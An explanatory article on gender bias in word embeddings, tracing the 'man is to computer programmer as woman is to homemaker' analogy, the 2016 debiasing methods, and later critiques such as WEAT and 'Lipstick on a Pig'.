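# "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker": gender bias in word embeddings

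## 2013 to 2016: word embeddings and the stereotyped analogies found in them

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers), learned from the words that appear near it in text. The analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" became the standard example of gender bias in an embedding. Researchers supplied the first three terms, and a calculation on the vectors returned the fourth. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), five researchers at Boston University and Microsoft Research, presented the analogy in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* in Barcelona in December 2016, at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work presented at a workshop that June, already included the analogy.

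Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a widely used embedding. In 2013, Google had released word2vec, a method for learning word embeddings, along with an embedding already trained on about 100 billion words of Google News text. It holds 3 million words and phrases, each with a vector of 300 numbers. Researchers had tried such vectors in web search, sentiment analysis and the parsing of CVs. Bolukbasi and colleagues complained that none of the hundreds of papers on embeddings had noticed how sexist the embeddings were, though they credit Ben Schmidt with independently describing the bias in an October 2015 blog post.

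### How word2vec turns text into vectors

word2vec gives every word a vector of random numbers to begin with, then passes through the text and adjusts the numbers as it goes. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, proposed two ways of doing this. In skip-gram, the program uses a word to predict its neighbours. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) runs the opposite way and predicts a word from the neighbours on both sides. The Google News embedding came from CBOW, according to a message from Mikolov that Cultural Cartography's *vecs cbow300 googlenews*, a documentation page for the file, reproduces.

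Take the sentence "the nurse said she would call back". To train on "nurse", the program averages the vectors of the surrounding words, up to five on each side, into a single vector h. It compares h with the vector for "nurse" and with the vectors of three words drawn at random, r₁, r₂ and r₃. Then it nudges all the numbers so as to increase

log σ(nurse · h) + log σ(−r₁ · h) + log σ(−r₂ · h) + log σ(−r₃ · h)

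The dot stands for the dot product (multiply the two lists number by number and add the results), and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The total rises when "nurse" fits its surroundings and the random words do not. Each word has two vectors during training, one for its role as a neighbour and one for its role as the word to predict. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) introduced this shortcut, called negative sampling, because comparing with the whole vocabulary at every step would take too much computation.

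After billions of such steps, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. The program isn't given definitions of "nurse" or "woman". But if "nurse" often appears in the same contexts as "she" and "mother", its vector moves closer to theirs, and a stereotype enters the table in the same way as everything else in it.

Phrases can have their own vectors. The program counts how often two words appear next to each other, subtracts a small constant so that very rare pairs do not qualify, and divides by the product of the two words' separate counts. Pairs that score above a threshold become single entries, which is how "computer programmer" got its own vector.

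The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. This is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. In the example on Google's *word2vec* page, the nearest word to "france" is "spain" at 0.68, with "belgium" just behind at 0.67.

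### From king and queen to programmer and homemaker

Differences between vectors also turned out to carry meaning. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) found that in the vectors of an older kind of neural network, the step from "man" to "woman" was nearly the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Suppose each vector had only two numbers, the first for royalty and the second for gender, with man = (1, −1), woman = (1, 1) and king = (5, −1). Then king − man + woman = (5, 1), where one would expect to find "queen". Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions without such labels, and there is seldom a word at the exact point, so the program returns the nearest one.

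That gives the standard analogy rule, also known as 3CosAdd. For "a is to b as c is to what?":

return the word d, other than a, b and c, for which cos(d, b − a + c) is largest.

The ban on the three query words later became central to the dispute over the title analogy. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot noted in *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) that the analogy came from this rule.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, made the rule easier to understand. If all the word vectors have length 1, then the length of b − a + c is the same for every candidate d and cannot affect the ranking. What remains is a sum of three ordinary similarities:

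cos(d, b) − cos(d, a) + cos(d, c)

"Homemaker" was the answer because, among the words allowed, it had the highest total of similarity to "computer programmer" plus similarity to "woman", minus similarity to "man". This rule can go wrong. When Levy and Goldberg tested the rule on "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", it returned Mosul instead of Iraq, because Mosul's high similarity to Baghdad (0.755, against 0.631 for Iraq) outweighed the other terms. On Google's set of about 19,500 test questions, the rule was right 63% of the time with Levy and Goldberg's word2vec vectors.

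### A search for pairs, starting from she and he

A question with three chosen words depends a good deal on who chooses them. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted something more systematic, so they built a generator that takes only "she" and "he" and searches the embedding for pairs x, y such that she is to x as he is to y. They first scaled all vectors to length 1. The score of a pair is

S(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if ‖x − y‖ ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

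A pair scores highly if the step from y to x is almost parallel to the step from "he" to "she". The length of the step from y to x does not affect the score as long as it is at most 1.

Without that limit, a search based on "he" and "she" gives "her" as the best-scoring partner for almost any first word, because "her" differs from a random word mainly in being more feminine. Levy and Goldberg had found the same problem two years earlier. When they matched directions and ignored distances, accuracy on the Google questions fell from 63% to 15%. They explained that for "man is to woman as king is to what?", such a method tends to find feminine words but not necessarily royal ones.

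For vectors of length 1, ‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2cos(x, y), so a distance of at most 1 means a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, or an angle of at most 60 degrees. Two random vectors in 300 dimensions are close to perpendicular, about 1.4 apart, so a limit of 1 keeps only pairs of clearly related words. A lower limit would give near-synonyms, and a higher one would give vaguer, more "creative" pairs. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) uses 1 because it often worked well, and one NIPS reviewer objected that the paper did not analyse the choice.

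They also tried the more obvious method of extending the standard rule to pairs, looking for x − y as close as possible to she − he in both length and direction. Apart from words that refer to one gender by definition, this mostly produced pairs with little connection to gender, such as east–west and seventh inning–eighth inning. Their own score produced volleyball–football and interior designer–architect.

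The generator is therefore a tool for finding gendered pairs, so finding them is not in itself evidence of bias. Mother–father, for example, is gendered but harmless. Whether the results show bias depends on which pairs the generator produces, so the authors asked human judges to assess them.

### What the crowd workers said

The search covered 26,377 lower-case words and phrases of fewer than 20 characters, drawn from the 50,000 most frequent entries in the Google News embedding. The researchers took the 150 top-scoring pairs, allowing no word to appear twice as x, and showed them to workers in the United States on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Ten workers judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. The researchers asked about stereotypes rather than "bias" because they expected people to agree more on what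 their culture's stereotypes are, and to be more comfortable reporting them than their own prejudices.

At least five of the ten workers rated 72 of the 150 pairs as appropriate, and by the authors' count at least five rated 29 as stereotyped. The second figure seems to rest on a stricter cut-off than the stated one: in the full list of votes, 29 pairs have six or more votes for "stereotype" and 38 have five or more. A few of the votes:

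| Pair (she–he) | Appropriate, of 10 | Stereotyped, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| midwife–doctor | 1 | 10 |
| sewing–carpentry | 2 | 9 |
| nurse–surgeon | 1 | 9 |
| softball–baseball | 4 | 8 |
| hairdresser–barber | 6 | 5 |
| lovely–brilliant | 0 | 4 |
| kinda–guy | 1 | 0 |
| queen–king | 10 | 0 |

Roughly one pair in five reflected a stereotype, about half were ordinary gender pairs, and the rest were nonsensical or borderline. In the earlier workshop version, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a larger set, the top 1,000 pairs. Workers judged 21% of them stereotyped and 32% nonsensical, while 505 pairs received no votes for "stereotype".

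These proportions describe only the top of a ranking, since 26,377 words can form almost 350 million pairs and the workers saw the few that aligned best with she and he. The instructions may also have raised some of the counts, because they gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as a sample stereotype, and several of the highest-rated pairs are variations on it. That example could hardly explain the votes for sewing–carpentry, though, or for cosmetics–pharmaceuticals, which eight workers marked as stereotyped. One NIPS reviewer also questioned the reliance on American judges, because stereotypes vary so much between cultures.

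### Occupations, and why counting words misleads

"Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" also uses a simpler test that needs no analogies. It measures how far each occupation in a list lies along the line from "he" to "she". These two words were chosen over "man" and "woman" because they are frequent and have fewer other senses ("man" can also mean mankind). The list leaves out words like "businesswoman", whose spelling shows the gender. The occupations furthest towards "she" were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser. Those furthest towards "he" were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect. "Homemaker" comes first on the "she" list, so its appearance in the title analogy looks less like a fluke of one query.

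Ten crowd workers also rated each occupation as stereotypically female, stereotypically male or neutral. The Spearman correlation between their ordering and the embedding's was 0.51, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this a strong correlation, but "moderate" would be fairer, as many occupations must sit in places that the workers' ratings would not predict. The researchers repeated the measurement on vectors from GloVe, a different algorithm, trained on text from across the web. The positions of the occupations correlated at 0.81 with those in the Google News embedding, so neither word2vec nor the habits of journalists can be the whole explanation. The researchers remark that one might have hoped for little bias in text by professional journalists.

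Counting how often "nurse" occurs beside "male" and "female" gives the wrong answer about which gender the word is associated with. "Male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is far more frequent than "male quarterback", because people tend to mention what is unexpected and leave the rest unsaid, which linguists call reporting bias. A plain count would therefore make nursing look like a more masculine job than playing quarterback. In the embedding, however, "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male". The authors attribute this to indirect evidence, because the position of "nurse" depends on all the contexts it shares with other words, and "male nurse" is only a small part of them. They suggest that embeddings could therefore be used to study the associations in a body of text, much as psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to detect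 associations that people do not report about themselves.

### Could an embedding make bias worse?

Stereotypes in a word embedding are useful to someone studying the texts it was trained on. But "Man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" argues that when an embedding is used inside other software, it could amplify bias as well as reflect it. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical search for a computer science PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, where the directory has 127 student pages that differ only in the names. An embedding can improve the search because it places "graduate research assistant" near "phd student", which helps find relevant pages that don't contain the exact query. But it also places computing terms closer to men's names than to women's, and the paper reports that it completes "John is to computer programmer as Mary is to" with "homemaker".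 The search engine would therefore rank John's page above Mary's even if the pages were otherwise the same.

Adam Kalai, one of the five authors, explained the amplification in a post for the Social Media Collective, a research blog. Most programmers are already men, and such a ranking would push the few women further down the results, where fewer people would see them. He added that deleting names from the embedding would not solve the problem, because "computer programmer" is also closer to "baseball" than to "gymnastics", and a page may mention a sport. The 2016 paper proposed a geometric method for removing such associations.

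Bolukbasi and colleagues used the search engine as an illustration. Nobody built it or counted how often a woman's page would rank below a man's. They based the example on a proof-of-concept study in which word vectors improved search results, and said in the workshop paper that they did not know whether any mainstream search engine used embeddings. The example also suits their argument unusually well because the two pages are identical apart from a name, so the smallest difference in similarity settles their order. The same difference might not change the order of real pages with different content.

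## 2016: the method for removing gender bias from an embedding

To remove a direction g of length 1 from a word vector w, one subtracts the part of w that lies along g, which is (w · g)g, leaving w − (w · g)g. Ben Schmidt had already done this with gender in a blog post, *Rejecting the gender binary* (2015). He trained word2vec on about 14 million student reviews from RateMyProfessors.com, then subtracted two directions, he − she and man − woman, from every word vector. Before the change, the words nearest to "she" included "bubbly" and "ditzy". Afterwards the nearest was "he", and "guy" had risen from 1,826th place to about sixth. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) credits Schmidt with the first algorithm for debiasing word embeddings, though his post was more an experiment in what language would look like without gender than an attempt to fix software.

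Subtracting gender from every word would give "grandmother" and "grandfather" nearly the same vector, and likewise "queen" and "king". Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to keep gender in the words that have it by definition and remove it from all others. Their main method, hard debiasing, therefore needs a list of words as well as a gender direction.

### Finding the gender direction

No single pair is a reliable guide to gender, partly because words like "man" have other senses. The researchers therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the direction along which a set of points spreads out most. With pairs x₁, y₁ to x₁₀, y₁₀, the gender direction g is the vector of length 1 that maximises

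((x₁ − y₁) · g)² + ((x₂ − y₂) · g)² + … + ((x₁₀ − y₁₀) · g)²

Getting this result requires measuring each word from the midpoint of its own pair. The paper describes the step more loosely, as finding the principal components of the ten differences. The programmers of Responsibly, a Python library that reimplements the method, compared this description with the original code and flagged it as a mistake. Ordinary PCA first subtracts the average of the data. Since all ten differences run from male to female, that would remove most of what they have in common.

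The top component explained most of the variation among the ten pairs, whereas for ten random vectors the share explained declines gradually from one component to the next. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) put the first component's share at about 48% and the first five's combined share at nearly 80%, so a single direction captures much of gender but far from all of it.

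Crowd workers also supplied 100 words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and 100 gendered by stereotype, such as "sewing". Checking whether each word lay closer to "she" or to "he" gave the expected gender for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The check was meant to support the choice of pairs, but it also shows that the direction doesn't separate definitions from stereotypes, so the method needs another way to do that.

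### From 218 gender-specific words to 6,449

Most words are gender-neutral, so the researchers listed the exceptions. They searched the 26,377 words of their filtered vocabulary for those whose definition in WordNet, a lexical database, contained a word like "female", "husband" or "girl". They then reviewed the hundreds of results by hand. For example, they removed "mating", which had come up because its definition mentions a male and a female. When in doubt, they treated a word as neutral, including all words for clothing. That left 218 gender-specific words. They acknowledge that the choice is partly subjective, and the list includes some odd entries, such as "feminism", "diva", "handyman" and "deer".

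The full Google News embedding was too large to check this way, so the researchers trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that fits a flat boundary between two groups of points. It learns a vector a and a number b from the labelled words, then classes a new word w as gender-specific if a · w + b is positive. It classed 6,231 more entries in the rest of the embedding as gender-specific, for a total of 6,449.

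The classifier's accuracy was above 99%, but calling every word neutral would also have scored about 99%, since only 218 of the 26,377 words were gender-specific. With both groups weighted equally, accuracy was 95%. The F-score, which drops when a classifier misses gender-specific words or wrongly flags neutral ones, was only 0.63 out of 1.

Errors in the list matter because a word on it keeps its gender component. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, found "wolf_cub" and "Au_Lait" on the extended list but not "godfather". They then counted how many strongly gendered analogies survived debiasing. With the 2016 list, 16.5% of the appropriate analogies and 80.0% of the stereotyped ones survived, though the aim was to keep the former and remove the latter. They replaced the list with a rule that debiases a word only if it lies more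 along a direction built from stereotyped pairs, such as doctor–midwife, than along one built from definitional pairs. With this rule, 94.9% of the appropriate analogies and 36.7% of the stereotyped ones survived. The difference came from the choice of words to debias, since the subtraction was the same in both cases.

### Neutralize, then equalize

Neutralizing removes the gender component from each gender-neutral word w and scales the result back to length 1:

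w → (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

Equalizing deals with pairs such as she–he. For a pair with vectors e₁ (female) and e₂ (male), let μ = (e₁ + e₂)/2 be the midpoint and ν = μ − (μ · g)g the midpoint without its gender component. If g points towards the female side, the new vectors are

e₁ → ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g
e₂ → ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

The two words now share everything except gender, and in gender they are exact opposites.

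A made-up embedding with two dimensions shows why both steps are necessary. Let the first number be gender, so that g = (1, 0), and take

programmer = (−0.28, 0.96), she = (0.8, 0.6), he = (−0.6, 0.8)

The similarity of "programmer" to "she" is −0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.6 = 0.352, and to "he" it is 0.936. Neutralizing turns "programmer" into (0, 0.96), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1). Its similarity is now 0.6 to "she" and 0.8 to "he". It is still closer to "he" because the two pronouns also differ in the second number, which is independent of g.

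Equalizing removes that difference. The midpoint of "she" and "he" is (0.1, 0.7), so ν = (0, 0.7), and √(1 − 0.49) = 0.714. The pair becomes (0.714, 0.7) and (−0.714, 0.7), and "programmer" has a similarity of 0.7 to both. Any neutralized word is equally similar to both words of any equalized pair, because the two words differ only along g and the neutralized word has no component there.

Measuring from the midpoint keeps the vectors for pairs like female–male distinct. Both words lie on the female side of the gender direction, perhaps because of the reporting bias behind phrases like "male nurse", so without centring they would have identical vectors.

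Equalizing also erases differences that someone might want to keep. English speakers "grandfather" a regulation but never "grandmother" one, and a program that predicts text should reflect that. On the other hand, "babysit" starts out much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", and equalizing removes that difference while keeping "babysit" closer to both words than to "gal" and "guy".

Bolukbasi and colleagues did not prove that the result matches an embedding trained on text without gender bias. Ethayarajh and colleagues later proved this for a family of embeddings that includes GloVe and skip-gram with negative sampling, but under conditions that hard debiasing doesn't meet. The vectors must keep their original lengths, and one must subtract every direction that the pairs span, not just the principal component. The proof also assumes that the embedding reproduces the statistics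 of its text without error. Even then, it covers only the listed pairs, so a word that is neutral between "man" and "woman" may still be more strongly associated with "policeman" than with "policewoman".

### The soft variant

For uses where equalizing does too much damage, the paper offers soft debiasing. It looks for a single matrix T, applied to every word vector, that minimises

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

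W holds all the word vectors as columns, N holds the gender-neutral ones, and B is the gender direction. The part before the plus sign grows when similarities between words change, and the part after it grows when neutral words still have a gender component. The number λ, set to 0.2 in the experiments, controls how much weight the second part gets relative to the first. A very large λ gives the same result as neutralizing, and a small one leaves the embedding almost as it was.

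In the June 2016 workshop paper, Bolukbasi and colleagues presented only this kind of method. They asked crowd workers for words likely to reflect gender stereotypes, fitted the matrix on 350 of them and tested it on the other 88. The variance of the test words along the he–she line fell from 0.02 to 0.001, while the variance of randomly chosen words hardly changed (0.005 to 0.0055).

In the later paper's crowd-rated analogy test, however, soft debiasing removed fewer stereotypes than hard debiasing. Other researchers have often built on the hard version. *Visualization for interactively adjusting the de-bias effect of word embedding* (2025) adds a simpler control to hard debiasing by letting the user choose what share of the gender component to subtract.

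### Measuring direct and indirect bias

The paper defines the direct bias of an embedding as the average size of the gender component over a set N of gender-neutral words:

DirectBias = (1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|ᶜ

The exponent c sets how strict the measure is. With c = 1, the score is the average overlap with g, and with c = 0, any overlap counts in full. The stricter setting might suit college admissions, for example, where even a slight preference is unacceptable. Direct bias was 0.08 for 327 occupations with c = 1.

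The paper takes this average as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but the average is small. Randomly oriented vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.046, so the typical occupation has less than twice the gender component expected by chance. The average also hides the extremes, such as "homemaker" and "maestro", where the stereotypes are clearest.

Indirect bias concerns two gender-neutral words that are similar because they share a gender association. Write w⊥ for w − (w · g)g. Then the share of the similarity between w and v that comes from gender is

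β(w, v) = (w · v − cos(w⊥, v⊥)) / (w · v)

This compares the similarity before and after removing the gender direction. The researchers tried it on the line from "football" to "softball", looking for the occupations furthest towards the softball end:

| Before debiasing | Similarity to "softball" attributed to gender | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| pitcher | −1% | pitcher |
| bookkeeper | 20% | infielder |
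| receptionist | 67% | major leaguer |
| registered nurse | 29% | bookkeeper |
| waitress | 35% | investigator |

"Pitcher" is close to "softball" because softball has pitchers, and gender contributes nothing. Removing the gender direction eliminates two-thirds of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Gender can account for a large share of the similarity even when two words are barely related. Suppose two words have gender components of 0.3 and 0.2 and a total similarity of 0.09. Gender contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 of that, and β is 64%.

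### What changed after debiasing

The researchers ran their analogy generator again on the debiased embedding and had crowd workers rate the top 150 pairs as before. The share judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%, while the number judged appropriate stayed about the same. The number of pairs with at least five stereotype votes fell from 38 to 13. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician".

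Part of this improvement follows from the algebra. Once "she" and "he" differ only along g, and neutral words have no component along g, the difference between two neutral words is always at right angles to she − he. The generator scores such pairs zero, so it could no longer return nurse–surgeon or sewing–carpentry, whatever associations remained between those words. Every pair in the new list contains at least one gender-specific word, including the remaining stereotypes, hostess–bartender, ballerina–dancer and diva–superstar.

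Direct bias has the same weakness when used as a test of debiasing. Hard debiasing subtracts the direction that the score measures, so the score must fall. Responsibly's documentation reports a drop from 0.073 to practically zero. Kresin and colleagues found the same drop in three kinds of embedding, while scores on WEAT, a test that compares how close two sets of words lie to two other sets, changed slowly and irregularly.

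The evidence on indirect bias is even weaker. The researchers said they had no ground truth to measure it against, so they checked it only by example, with the softball and football lists. The lists look better after debiasing, although "bookkeeper" is still among the top five.

Three standard benchmarks tested whether the embedding was still useful after debiasing. RG and WS test whether related words have similar vectors, and MSR consists of analogy questions.

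| | RG | WS | MSR analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Hard debiasing | 62.4 | 54.1 | 57.0 |
| Soft debiasing | 62.4 | 54.2 | 56.8 |

The scores barely changed, which is good for anyone who wants to use the debiased vectors. This is not very surprising, because removing one direction out of 300 changes the similarity of two typical neutral words by less than 0.01.

These benchmarks do not measure performance on practical language tasks, which two reviewers had asked about in reports published by NIPS (2016). Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), who include the lead author of the 2016 paper, tested such a task in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*. They trained networks to identify a person's occupation from a short biography, using 397,340 biographies and 28 occupations. For each occupation, they compared how often the networks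 correctly identified it for women and for men. The average gap was 9.1 percentage points with ordinary GloVe vectors and rose to 11.9 with hard debiasing.

Their explanation is that about 95% of the words in a biography are gender-neutral, and the stray gender components of those words obscure the signal from words like "she" or "Mr". Hard debiasing removes the stray components but keeps the gender in "she" and "Mr", which makes the signal clearer. When Prost and colleagues neutralized every word, including "he" and "she", much as Schmidt had done in 2015, the gap shrank to 6.9 points and accuracy hardly changed (81.7%, against 81.8% originally). Keeping gender in gender-specific words helps with analogies, but it was a mistake for this task.

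### "Debias society instead"

Bolukbasi and colleagues addressed the objection that embeddings merely reflect bias in society, so people should try to debias society instead. They replied that computer systems increasingly rely on embeddings, so less biased embeddings could slightly reduce bias in society, and that machine learning should at least not amplify it. They granted that the link between "computer programmer" and "he" might be a useful statistic in some applications, but recommended erring on the side of neutrality.

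Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan, who published their own study of bias in embeddings in 2017, raised a different objection. According to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), they argued that debiasing alters an AI's model of the world instead of how the AI acts on that model. On this view, it would be better to keep the embedding accurate and fix the decisions that software makes with it. The biography experiment gives this view some support, because the debiased embedding led to less equal decisions.

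An embedding can amplify the stereotypes in its text rather than "merely reflect" them. Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how strongly words were associated with gender in Wikipedia and in vectors trained on it. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, the average strength was nearly the same, 0.125 in the text and 0.119 in the vectors. For 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average rose from 0.253 to 0.450. The figure for "nurse" rose from 0.190 to 1.047, though "doctor" became less gendered.

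## 2017 to 2019: new tests of the analogy and of the debiasing

The standard analogy rule excludes the words in the question, so it could not have returned "computer programmer" for "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" Nissim and colleagues changed the code to allow any word as the answer and ran the query again on the Google News embedding. The top answer was "computer programmer", followed by "homemaker". "He is to doctor as she is to what?" gave "doctor", then "nurse".

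They argued that it is unfair to call the embedding biased for not returning "doctor" if the code cannot return it. They also asked what an unbiased answer would be. "He is to actor as she is to what?" has an obvious answer in "actress", but "computer programmer" has no female form, so the neutral answer would seem to be "computer programmer" itself, which the code cannot return.

The title pair also could not have come from the generator that Bolukbasi and colleagues built to avoid hand-picked questions, because the generator searched only the 50,000 most frequent words and "computer programmer" ranks 57,255th. When Nissim and colleagues lifted the cut-off and applied the generator's formula to "man", "woman" and "computer programmer", they got "schoolteacher".

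The settings also change the answer to "man is to doctor as woman is to what?". These are some of the answers from the generator's formula:

| Most frequent words searched | Distance limit 0.8 | Distance limit 1.0 | Distance limit 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | doctors | nurse | woman |
| 50,000 | doctors | midwife | woman |
| 100,000 | gynecologist | gynecologist | gynecologist |
| All 3 million | gynecologist | gynecologist | nurse midwife |

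Bolukbasi and colleagues used 50,000 words and a limit of 1, which gives "midwife". "Gynecologist" ranks 51,839th, so a slightly larger vocabulary would have given a medical specialty instead of a stereotype. Even that answer is hard to interpret, because "woman" in the query could be the doctor or the patient. The standard rule returns "veterinarian" when "dog" replaces "woman". But the settings don't explain everything, since with "he" and "she" instead of "man" and "woman", the generator's formula gives "nurse" whether or not the vocabulary is limited.

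Choosing which answers to report can distort the results further. In 2019, Thomas Manzini and colleagues published the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". According to Nissim and colleagues, Manzini's team had entered the query backwards, and the embedding had actually paired "caucasian" with "criminal" and "black" with "police". Manzini's team had still found stereotypes by picking from the top answers. They corrected the mistake in later versions.

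The generator's distance limit excludes words that are too far from the query word. A draft by Nissim and colleagues mistakenly said that it excludes words too similar to the query word, and that this is why the generator skips "magnificent" as the male counterpart of "lovely" and arrives at "brilliant". The published version describes the limit correctly. The generator favours "brilliant" because it ranks pairs by direction instead of closeness.

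### Why the rule picks a word from the question

Allowing the method to return a word from the question also makes it much worse at ordinary analogies. Its answer to "Man is to king as woman is to what?" becomes "king". Nissim and colleagues found that accuracy, averaged over the categories of Google's test questions, fell from 71% to 21%.

The formula explains why. In "a is to b as c is to what?", the word b has a similarity of 1 to itself, so another word d can beat it only if

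[cos(d, c) − cos(d, a)] − [cos(b, c) − cos(b, a)] > 1 − cos(d, b)

With a = man and c = woman, each bracket measures how much closer a word is to "woman" than to "man". To rank above b, a word with a similarity of 0.6 to b must score at least 0.4 higher than b on this measure, and even "queen" does not exceed "king" by enough.

So the answer "computer programmer" does not show that the phrase is gender-neutral, just as the answer "king" does not show that kings can be women. Bolukbasi and colleagues had explained in an appendix that the rule has to exclude the query words because the closest word is often one of them. They added that the next-best answer is often a near-synonym, which fits the analogy equally well in either direction. This was one reason they designed the generator.

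Comparing the answers for women with those for men is more informative. When Nissim and colleagues asked for the female counterpart of a male doctor, the top ten answers included "nurse", "pediatrician" and "midwife". The reverse query gave "surgeon", "cardiologist" and "neurosurgeon" instead. Some of the difference comes from specialties whose patients are women, but that can't account for "nurse" or "surgeon". The title analogy is weak evidence by itself, but the rankings behind it do contain stereotypes. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings encode human biases but object to using analogies to measure them.

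### WEAT, a test without analogies

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016), which *Science* published in 2017. They modelled WEAT on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words.

WEAT compares two sets of target words, X and Y, with two sets of attribute words, A and B. For example, X could be eight men's names, Y eight women's names, A eight career words such as "salary", and B eight family words such as "wedding". The association of one name w is

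s(w) = (average of cos(w, a) over A) − (average of cos(w, b) over B)

and the effect size is

(average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the names)

The effect size lies between −2 and 2. To test whether chance could explain it, one divides the sixteen names into two groups of eight in all 12,870 possible ways. The p-value is the share of these divisions that produce a larger difference than the one observed.

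In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Female words were also more associated with the arts than with mathematics (1.06) or science (1.24). The researchers repeated the tests on the Google News embedding, the source of the title analogy, and again found large, statistically significant effects.

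Caliskan and colleagues also compared the vectors of 50 occupations with American labour statistics. The more strongly an occupation's vector was associated with women, the larger the share of women in the job, with a correlation of 0.90. An embedding's gender associations are therefore partly accurate information about employment, which could be useful to a historian studying old job advertisements but harmful in software that assesses applicants. This was one reason they were sceptical of debiasing, which they called "fairness through blindness". They warned that prejudice can return through proxies, which are other information correlated with gender.

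Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that WEAT's effect size is always 2 or −2 if each set contains only one word. The effect size is the difference between two numbers divided by their standard deviation, which is half the distance between them, so the size of the difference cancels out. In one example, "door" was more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Both results had a p-value of 0, because the only other way to divide the two words reverses the sign.

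They also proved that WEAT can find bias in a neutral word if the male and female attribute words differ in frequency, because cosine similarity divides by vector length and more frequent words tend to have longer vectors. This matters less for gender, since pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common, and Caliskan and colleagues used eight words per set rather than one. But even with larger sets, a high effect size can reflect differences that are consistent but very small.

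### Debiased words still group by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender could still be recovered after hard debiasing. They took the debiased Google News vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues had released and excluded the listed gender-specific words, leaving 26,189 words. They measured each word's original bias as its component along he − she before debiasing.

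| Test | Before | After hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match original bias (1,000 words) | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correlation of original bias with bias of neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 |
| The same correlation for occupations | 0.747 | 0.606 |
| Classifier accuracy (4,000 words) | 98.25% | 88.88% |

For the clustering test, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words and divided them into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points without using labels. A random division would match the original bias about half the time.

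The second test measured what share of a word's nearest neighbours had originally been male-biased or female-biased. After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so its neighbours still indicate its original gender bias.

For the last test, Gonen and Goldberg trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and had it predict the original bias of the other 4,000. This test comes closest to the practical danger they worried about. A program that screens CVs could learn from biased past decisions to prefer men, using words that are not explicitly about gender, and then extend that preference to similar words. They considered this a more realistic route to discrimination than stereotyped analogies, which they called "party tricks".

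They also repeated the three gender tests from WEAT on the debiased vectors, using people's names in all three because hard debiasing handles words like "girl" and "brother" well. All three associations were still statistically significant, with p-values of 0 for career and family, 0.00016 for mathematics and arts, and 0.0467 for science and arts. They did not report effect sizes, so the results don't show how much the associations weakened.

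The clustering and classifier tests use the most strongly biased words, which are easier to separate than typical words. The female list includes "breastfeeding", "bra" and "mums", and the male list includes "rookie" and "training camp". An algorithm could sort many of these by topic, and it is hard to say how much of that grouping reflects stereotypes. The occupation list avoids this problem because its words were not chosen for extreme bias, and there too the correlation remained substantial.

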